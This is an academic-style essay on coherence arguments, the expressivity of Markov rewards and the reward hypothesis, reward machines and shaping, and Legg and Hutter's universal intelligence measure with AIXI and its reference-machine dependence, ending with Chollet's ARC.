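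Thornley contends that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this is because of a fault in their degrees of belief, not in their preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

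Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms themselves. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the fullest set, covering all four axioms. Thornley points out that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume the fourth axiom, completeness.

An agent's preferences are incomplete if there are two options where it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of cash would make her prefer that pile. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

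A trader might exploit the gap in her preferences. Suppose she owns the egg and a dollar. She has no preference between these and the album, so she may swap them for it. She also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so she may then swap the album for the egg, losing a dollar for nothing. But her preferences never forced her to make either swap. She can avoid the loss by following a policy Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. Having turned down the egg with the dollar, she will not accept the egg without it, so she keeps the album.

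Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down A and must choose between X and Y. The policy forbids X because X is worse than A, which leaves only Y, which is worse than X. Y is then also worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A. The proof assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences.

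Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* gives a reason to doubt the assumption of transitivity. If one option never does worse than another, his Never Worse Principle forbids an agent to prefer the other. He argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle, and that violating transitivity exposes the agent to money pumps. If he is right, a defender of incomplete preferences must either reject the principle or do without Thornley's proof.

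Shah, who had his own doubts about coherence arguments, disputed Thornley's title in the comments with a theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and never loses money overall on a round trip. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to return to the first. Otherwise it would be open to a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it only rules out cycles, which is less than expected-utility theory needs. The theorem also assumes completeness, as Shah had noted, since the agent has a price for every move. They largely agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

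Even without a theorem, there could be some pressure towards coherence. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies to Shah that coherence arguments only need to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, not rule any out. Levine suggests competition as one source of this pressure. Agents with exploitable preferences end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that behave like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way.

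Training could have a similar effect. If developers score a system on the results it achieves, a policy of going around in circles will score badly and training will tend to eliminate it, even if the policy perfectly maximizes some odd function over histories. This is a good answer to the triviality objection, but it relies on how developers train systems, not on the axioms. It also applies only to inconsistencies that lower the system's score during training. Being open to a money pump, for example, doesn't lower the score of a system that never meets a trader.

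Pressure of this kind would still not determine an agent's ends. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can escape the money pump by reversing any one of those preferences, and its favourite becomes A, B or C depending on which one it reverses.

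## Reward functions and the reward hypothesis

A utility function can score an entire history, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have to wait until the end to find out its score. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a number, called a reward, at every step and tries to maximize the total. The designer decides what earns reward, and the learning algorithm works the same way regardless. How neutral reinforcement learning is about objectives therefore depends on which goals a designer can express as rewards.

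### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define one by six things:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- the probability of starting in each state
- a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each action in each state
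- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

"Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest step.

The return of a history is its discounted total reward, *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …, where *R*₀ is the reward at the first step. If γ is 0.5 and an agent receives 2, then −1, then 4, and nothing afterwards, its return is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Discounting makes early rewards count for more and keeps the total finite for an agent that never stops. The value of a policy is the return an agent expects from following it. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

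Markov rewards make optimal policies easier to find. The value of being in state *s* and acting optimally from then on satisfies the Bellman equation,

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × the expected *V* of the next state].

An algorithm can therefore build up the value of each state from the values of its neighbours, without comparing whole histories. This method is called dynamic programming.

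### Two hypotheses about reward

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a number, the reward, that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy said, and every goal amounts to maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

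*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton also co-wrote, proposed that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. A squirrel that gathered as much food as possible, for example, would need to see, climb and remember where it had buried its nuts. This claim differs from the 2004 hypothesis, which is about what rewards can express rather than which abilities develop when an agent pursues one. Either could be true without the other. Even if some goals can't be expressed as rewards, a machine might still become intelligent by pursuing one that can.

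Silver and colleagues meant a scalar reward, a single number at each step. They wrote that it could represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and both risk-seeking and risk-averse utilities. They regarded methods that use several rewards as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) disputed this. Theorems about Markov rewards support Silver and colleagues' claim about weighted combinations but count against their claim about risk.

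### A task that fits no Markov reward

Suppose a robot alternates between two offices, starting at office 1, and leaves either tea or coffee at each stop. The staff want one office to get tea and the other coffee, but don't mind which gets which. The state is the office the robot is in. If the robot always leaves the same drink at a given office, it has four policies. Two of them are acceptable, (tea, coffee) and (coffee, tea), where the first drink is the one for office 1.

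The robot visits the offices in the same order whatever it serves, so each office's contribution to the total depends only on the drink it gets there. Call the contributions *f*₁ and *f*₂. (If γ is 0.5, *f*₁ is 4/3 times the reward for the drink at office 1, and *f*₂ is 2/3 times the reward for the drink at office 2.) The value of a policy is *f*₁ + *f*₂. A reward that expresses the task must make each acceptable policy better than each unacceptable one:

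- For (tea, coffee) to beat (tea, tea), *f*₂(coffee) must be greater than *f*₂(tea).
- For (coffee, tea) to beat (coffee, coffee), *f*₂(tea) must be greater than *f*₂(coffee).

These requirements contradict each other, so no Markov reward expresses the task, whatever the discount factor.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) gave an example of the same form in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

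A designer could avoid the problem by choosing one arrangement and giving the robot 1 point for each tea at office 1 and each coffee at office 2. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Under the designer's reward, with γ at 0.5, (tea, coffee) has a value of 2 and (tea, tea) a value of 4/3, but (coffee, tea), which would make the staff just as happy as (tea, coffee), has a value of 0, the lowest of the four. Learning algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

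Abel and colleagues gave algorithms that either find a suitable reward or report that there is none. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the discounted number of times the agent can expect to take that action there. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and computers can solve large sets of these efficiently. The researchers tried one of the algorithms on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tested, some sets had no Markov reward that fitted them, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results don't show how often designers will run into the problem, because random sets of policies are not much like the goals people have.

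### When preferences fit a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues found it unsatisfying to define a goal by the policies that achieve it, because a goal that already determines what to do in every state leaves little need for intelligence. They defined a goal as a set of preferences over probability distributions of histories, without reference to any environment. The environment determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to work out how to bring about good ones. The agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, it always prefers the distribution of histories that the first policy produces.

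This definition rules out one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so a preference over histories cannot favor one over the other. The tea-and-coffee task remains a problem.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms of the utility theorem, some utility function *u* over histories represents those preferences. One can then define the reward for each step as the change in *u* at that step, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The reward hypothesis is therefore trivially true if one accepts the four axioms and lets rewards depend on the entire history. But calculating such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

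Markov rewards need a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be a single step, let *A* and *B* be any two distributions of histories, and let *t*·*A* mean that *t* happens first and then *A*. The axiom allows the discount γ(*t*) to vary from step to step between 0 and 1. It requires the agent to be indifferent between these two gambles:

- *t*·*A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise *B*
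- *t*·*B* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise *A*

Suppose *t* is an hour's wait at an airport, *A* is a good holiday, *B* is a bad one, and γ(*t*) is 1. Each gamble then gives an even chance of a good or a bad holiday, and an even chance of having to wait. They differ only in which holiday the wait comes before, and under the axiom the agent is indifferent between them.

Setting the expected utilities of the two gambles equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) gives

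*u*(*t*·*A*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*B*) = *u*(*t*·*B*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*A*).

Now let *A* be a single history *h*, and let *B* be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Then *t*·*B* is just *t*. If *r*(*t*) stands for its utility, the equation becomes

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. For the rewards 2, −1 and 4 with a discount of 0.5, the last step is worth 4, the last two are worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and all three are worth 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, as before. Bowling and colleagues also proved the converse, so a Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The preferences also determine the discount, which is 1 throughout if only the total reward matters and can fall to 0 where an episode ends.

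To see how the tea-and-coffee task violates the fifth axiom, let *A* be coffee at office 2 and *B* be tea at office 2. According to the axiom,

*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*)[*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

The difference *u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*) must be positive if office 1 got tea, because *A* is then better, and negative if office 1 got coffee, because *B* is then better. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two later histories but cannot change its sign.

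So far the agent has been able to calculate its reward from its own observations, which Bowling and colleagues call subjective goals. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who sends the agent its reward and may observe things the agent doesn't. A designer who can see both desks could give the robot 1 point whenever the drinks on them differ. This reward is Markov in terms of what the designer sees, even though the robot sees only one office at a time.

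### Goals that fail

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to question the completeness axiom, which requires a ranking of every pair of options. Happiness and justice may not be comparable, and a walk on the beach and eating breakfast may have no common measure. A designer who has no view about how two such things compare can still write a reward function, but that function will rank them anyway, and the agent will act on the ranking.

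Suppose a factory can run a dirty process, which earns 1 unit of profit and uses up one emission permit, or a clean one, which earns nothing and gains a permit. Its owner wants the highest expected profit that doesn't reduce the expected number of permits.

| Plan | Expected profit | Expected change in permits | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly dirty | 1 | −1 | No |
| 50% dirty, 50% clean | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
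| 25% dirty, 75% clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |

The owner prefers the 50% plan to the certainly dirty one. By the independence axiom, the owner should keep this preference if each plan is replaced by a coin flip between that plan and the clean process. The coin flip turns the 50% plan into the 25% plan and the certainly dirty plan into the 50% plan, so the owner should prefer the 25% plan to the 50% plan. But the 50% plan earns more and stays within the limit, so the owner prefers it. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that no reward function can express such goals.

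Bowling and colleagues also give a reason to be suspicious of these goals. The limit applies to an average over everything that might have happened, so what the factory should do after a coin lands heads can depend on what it would have done after tails. They think defending this is much harder than rejecting independence. An owner who cared about the permits actually used would not have this problem.

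*Several objectives.* Suppose a truck takes water to one of two villages each day, and a planner wants the worse-off village to do as well as possible. The best policy is to toss a fair coin each morning, so that each village can expect half the deliveries. Suppose instead that the truck earns a reward for each delivery, with a fixed amount for each village. If the rewards are equal, every division of the deliveries is equally good, including one that leaves a village with nothing. If they differ, the best policy is to send all the water to the village with the larger reward.

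Skalse and Abate proved that when a rule ranks policies by their expected totals on several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes rules that put one objective strictly before another and rules that count how many objectives reach a threshold.

A reward made of several numbers at each step can express more than a single number can. The tea-and-coffee robot could have one score for tea and another for coffee, and a policy would be acceptable if both scores were above zero. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterizes it.

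A utility function can make an agent cautious about money by giving each extra euro less utility than the one before. An agent that maximizes expected reward has no such caution about its accumulated reward. It prefers a 50% chance of 11 points to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. To make it more cautious without changing how it ranks histories, a designer would need a second reward function that counts large returns for less. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can do this if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, because any two Markov rewards that rank every conceivable history in the same order have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. The agent would therefore still take the gamble.

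A designer can avoid this result in some environments because many conceivable histories cannot happen there. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work in a different one.

An agent that is cautious about its total reward generally needs memory, because the value of a further gain depends on what it already has. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Suppose its score is its average total minus three times the variance. If it always takes the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If it takes the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The agent can follow this better policy only if it remembers its first reward. Memory doesn't solve every problem about risk, because some cautious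 preferences also violate the independence axiom.

Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it actually does. In a building with one-way doors, a designer could list the rooms from which a robot cannot get back to the entrance and penalize it for entering them, but another building would need a different list. Skalse and Abate proved that a suitable Markov reward exists for each environment, but that no single one works in all of them. Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal excludes such instructions because it is based on histories, which record what happened but not what else was possible.

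### Giving the reward a memory

A reward machine supplies the memory that a Markov reward lacks. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines it as a finite set of machine states with a starting state, a rule for how events move the machine between them, and a reward function for each move. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent has to pick up a key and then open a door, and the machine can keep track of whether the agent has the key.

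A machine for the tea-and-coffee robot needs three states: nothing served yet, tea served last, and coffee served last. It gives 1 point whenever the robot serves a different drink from the last one, and nothing otherwise. With a discount of 0.5, both acceptable policies earn 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, and the other two earn nothing. If the designer treats the machine's state as part of the environment's state, the reward is Markov again, and ordinary learning algorithms can use it.

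The designer of a reward machine has to know in advance which events matter, and a machine with finitely many states cannot keep an unlimited count. Engineers can translate instructions written in temporal logic into reward machines, but Gómez Ruiz and colleagues warn that the resulting machines are typically large and can obscure the original task. Adding memory resembles redescribing outcomes to account for the hospital administrator's coin toss. In the extreme case, the state contains the entire history, and the reward hypothesis is again trivial for anyone who accepts the four utility axioms.

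### Different rewards for one goal

Some goals cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, while others can be expressed by many. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to the wording of a sentence, and the preferences the function represents to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

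Reward shaping can also change the rewards without changing the goal. A designer adds extra rewards for signs of progress, so that the agent can learn before it reaches a distant goal. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. If she gives herself a point for every minute she improves on the day before, she can collect points forever by alternating slow days with fast ones. If she also loses a point for every minute she gets slower, alternating gains her nothing overall.

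In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, to show how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Over a history that begins in *s*₀, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

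Each positive term cancels with the negative term after it, so the sum is −Φ(*s*₀) as long as the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. Extra rewards of other forms may change which policy is optimal. Because two very different reward functions can encode the same goal, we can't reliably tell what an agent is aiming at from which steps earn reward.

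### Reward as one language among several

Abel and Ho treat Markov reward as one of several languages for goals, alongside constraints, strict priorities, logical formulas about time, and programs that output rewards. Some of the others can express goals that Markov rewards cannot, but they may be harder to compute with. Markov rewards allow dynamic programming, while strict priorities, according to Abel and Ho, do not. The choice of description can matter even when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. "Cook at home more" is a better starting point for planning than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

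Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call the reward hypothesis their third dogma but accept that it is hardly a dogma, because Sutton meant it to organize people's thinking about goals. They recommend that researchers learn what the five axioms require and stay open to other ways of describing goals. They add that preferences are themselves only one way of describing goals.

Reinforcement learning with Markov rewards is neutral only among the goals that those rewards can express. These limits have little to do with whether a goal is good. For example, giving a robot a point for every cup it smashes fits the formalism, but dividing water fairly between two villages does not.

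The limits of reward functions are also a poor guide to what machines can do. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for some tasks of three kinds: those with several objectives, those that call for caution, and those that depend on what an agent could do. A programmer could make the tea-and-coffee robot do its job with a single line of code.

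## Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence across all goals

A reward function lets a designer score an agent on one task. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent on every computable task and calling the weighted total its intelligence. Their formula is precise enough to show which goals the rational-agent model leaves open and which one it fixes.

### From a sentence to a formula

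In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter based their definition on what psychologists' definitions had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

To test this ability, the tester has to communicate the goal to the agent. Building it in would limit the agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude any agent without language. Legg and Hutter instead chose a reward signal, much as a dog trainer uses treats. In a narrow sense, the dog's goal is always to get another treat, but the trainer can give treats for fetching a ball or for staying off the sofa. Likewise, the agent's goal is always to maximize reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

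An environment in this scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. In one example from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head is always the best guess, but an agent that notices a bias should change its guess.

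The reward can depend on the whole history, so the measure avoids the limits of Markov rewards. Another of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, which is essentially the tea-and-coffee robot's task. The measure still leaves out goals that no expected total reward can express, such as dividing water fairly between two villages.

Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that scores would not depend on a choice of discount factor. They also required that a computer could calculate each environment's probabilities. That still leaves infinitely many environments, which can't all have the same positive weight because the weights would add up to infinity.

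Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, makes simplicity exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop can print it. Most irregular strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. The complexity of an environment is the complexity of its description, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. If *V*(*π*, *μ*) is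 the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, the agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all the admissible environments.

The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which can differ from how difficult it is. An environment with intricate rules is complex, but if every action in it earns the maximum reward, an agent that does nothing will get the maximum score.

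### Two agents in two environments

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits, so their weights would be 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A does very well in the first and badly in the second, while agent B is mediocre in both.

| | Reward in first | Reward in second | Score with *K* = 1 and 3 | Score with *K* = 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
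| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

Agent A scores 0.9/2 + 0.1/8 = 0.4625 and beats agent B. On another reference machine, the first environment might need the longer program. If the two complexities swap, agent A's score falls to 0.1625 and agent B ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can affect *K*. Any universal computer can simulate any other given the right translation program, so switching machines changes any complexity by at most the length of that program. In the example, no complexity changed by more than two bits. But *K* is an exponent in the weights, so a two-bit change alters a weight by a factor of four, and a translation program of 100 bits could alter it by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

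The measure sums over infinitely many environments, so breadth matters more than excellence at any one task. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a single and fairly complex environment. They rank it below a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

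### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by giving every computable environment the weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. After each observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so environments that predicted the observation poorly lose weight. It then considers every course of action and every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

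Suppose AIXI faces two levers. In one possible environment, with a complexity of 1, only the left lever gives a reward. In the other, with a complexity of 3, only the right lever does. The reward for a correct pull is 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. The environments' weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so the left lever has an 80% chance of being the rewarding one. Either first pull reveals which lever gives the reward, so AIXI can then collect the remaining 1/2. AIXI therefore pulls left first, because that has an expected total of 0.8 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 0.9, while pulling right first has 0.2 × 1/2 + 1/2 = 0.6.

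An agent's score is, up to a constant, its expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to the weights. AIXI maximizes this quantity, so it gets the top score by construction. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the measure is good.

The agent with the top score does not necessarily get the best result in every environment. As in the example of the motorway and the overturned lorry, the choice with the best prospects can still turn out badly.

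Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every string. To be sure of finding the shortest program, one would have to run all the shorter candidates, but some never stop, and no general method can identify which. A tester could only estimate an agent's score, for instance by generating short programs at random and using them as environments.

### Neutral about rewards, partial to reward-seekers

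The formula weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that describes it, regardless of which goal the environment rewards. If the program that rewards an agent for keeping a light on is as short as the one that rewards it for keeping the light off, the two environments count equally. An environment that rewards smashing cups can count for more than one that rewards mending them, if its program is shorter.

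Goals with short descriptions dominate the total. A program that rewarded an agent for settling a quarrel fairly would presumably be very long, since it would need to describe people, quarrels and fairness. If it were 1,000 bits longer than the program for the light, its weight would be smaller by a factor of about 10^301. Most of what people care about would therefore make almost no difference to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

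Adding the results together requires a further assumption. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the weights presuppose that one can meaningfully compare different environments and combine them into one number. Someone who thinks skill at diplomacy and skill at geometry have no common scale will reject the total whatever the weights are.

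The measure is much less neutral about the agent's own goal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a version of AIXI that minimizes expected reward. This version makes the same kind of predictions as AIXI and plans just as far ahead, but it gets the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns a minimizer into a maximizer.

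An agent can do badly without being so contrary. One that predicted and planned as well as AIXI but wanted only to own teaspoons would score well in environments that rewarded owning teaspoons, or where earning reward was a way to get them. Elsewhere it would ignore the reward. By its own standard it would be as successful as any agent could be, and most people would call it extremely intelligent, but its universal intelligence could be low. The same is true of a version of AIXI with a different utility function in place of reward.

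Legg and Hutter's measure rates how well an agent pursues the goals it is given. They acknowledged that an agent might be intelligent in the abstract without having an objective, but they set this aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is a sensible choice for people who want machines to do what they are rewarded for. However, a high score only shows that an agent can serve many supplied goals. It doesn't show that an equally capable agent could have any possible final goal of its own. AIXI, for example, can serve many supplied goals, but its only final goal is reward.

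### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents the measure ranks as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter later proved that an unlucky choice of machine can be disastrous even for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, they define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. A suitable reference machine can assign this environment a very large weight. In one version of the construction, AIXI assigns it a probability of 10/11. They scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0, so deviating is worth at most 1/11,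 or about 0.09. AIXI will then stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

Experience cannot correct the mistake, because as long as AIXI obeys, the threatening environment makes the same predictions as a normal one, and the odds between them never change. Only deviating could reveal that the threat was empty, and AIXI assigns that too low an expected reward. A program that only forecasts the next symbol avoids this problem because it receives the correct symbol whatever it guessed, and changing its reference machine adds only a limited number of errors. But when the task is to predict bits for reward, a dogmatic AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right one time in three, which is worse than tossing a coin.

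The consequences for the measure are severe:

- An AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost as low as any agent can on a measure that uses another.
- For any given AIXI, some version of the measure gives it a score close to 0 while another agent scores close to 1. It is enough to put nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards every other first action.
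- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can come as close as one likes to the top score on some version of the measure.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They also say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. The obvious remedy is to require a natural machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for naturalness. Markus Müller tried to base one on how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Closeness to an ordinary machine also gives little protection, because with the threshold lowered from 0.1 to 0.001, ordinary programs need only about ten extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine.

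Adding deliberate exploration to AIXI would help the agent. One such design approaches the best achievable reward on average over time, whatever the reference machine, but it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because no action available there would earn much reward. Better exploration also does not settle which reference machine should define the score.

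### Are simple environments more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that people mean very different things by "simplicity", and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They cite recent work that defends preferring simple hypotheses in machine learning because doing so helps make learning reliable, without assuming that the truth is simple.

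Kolmogorov complexity resolves the complaint about vagueness, but only after someone has picked a reference machine. The complaint about likelihood is harder to answer. Complex environments must receive less weight on the whole, because the weights must have a finite sum and only finitely many environments fall below any given level of complexity. Legg and Hutter could point to this in reply, but the same constraint allows weights that peak at 50 bits or at 5,000, so it gives no reason to think that the actual world is simple.

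Dominitz and Manski also ask why scientists should settle on one hypothesis when they could make predictions under every plausible one. This objection has less force against AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence. Dominitz and Manski start from decision theory, under which an agent should discard dominated actions but has no uniquely best way to choose among the rest. AIXI gets a unique ranking of actions from the weights it gives to hypotheses.

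### Limited resources and efficient learning

AIXI has unlimited time to compute. Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, by contrast, requires an agent to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On his view, an agent that could calculate everything would have no need for intelligence.

Legg and Hutter replied that a condition about limited computation is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that no one would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

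The rat example supports Legg and Hutter on how people use the word "intelligence". However, a result by Leike and Hutter shows a drawback of ignoring how an agent computes its actions. A giant table that lists AIXI's actions for a limited number of steps, then repeats a single action forever, is a computable policy whose score can be as close to AIXI's as one likes. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of consequence, saying that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. The measure offers no guidance on how a machine with a fixed budget should use its computing time, which is the problem that the theory of bounded optimality starts from.

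François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring skill at all. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The definition accounts for how much the system already knew, how much experience it had, the range of tasks it covers, and how much those tasks differ from what it has met before. In a remark quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he calls intelligence a process and skill its output. Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed ten practice games and the other ten million. On Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal.

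Fast learning raises an agent's universal intelligence somewhat, because a slow learner misses rewards while finding out which actions produce them. But the measure deducts nothing for built-in knowledge. An agent that started with the right answers already stored would get the full score, while Chollet would count that knowledge against it.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), gives a solver a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. According to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models have nearly saturated the first version, which prompted two harder successors. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. This supports Chollet's complaint that accuracy alone leaves a lot out, but the comparison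 is of what the systems cost to run, which is closer to Wang's concern, and not of how much experience they needed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It also notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. In this respect his approach resembles Legg and Hutter's, in which the tester also supplies the task.

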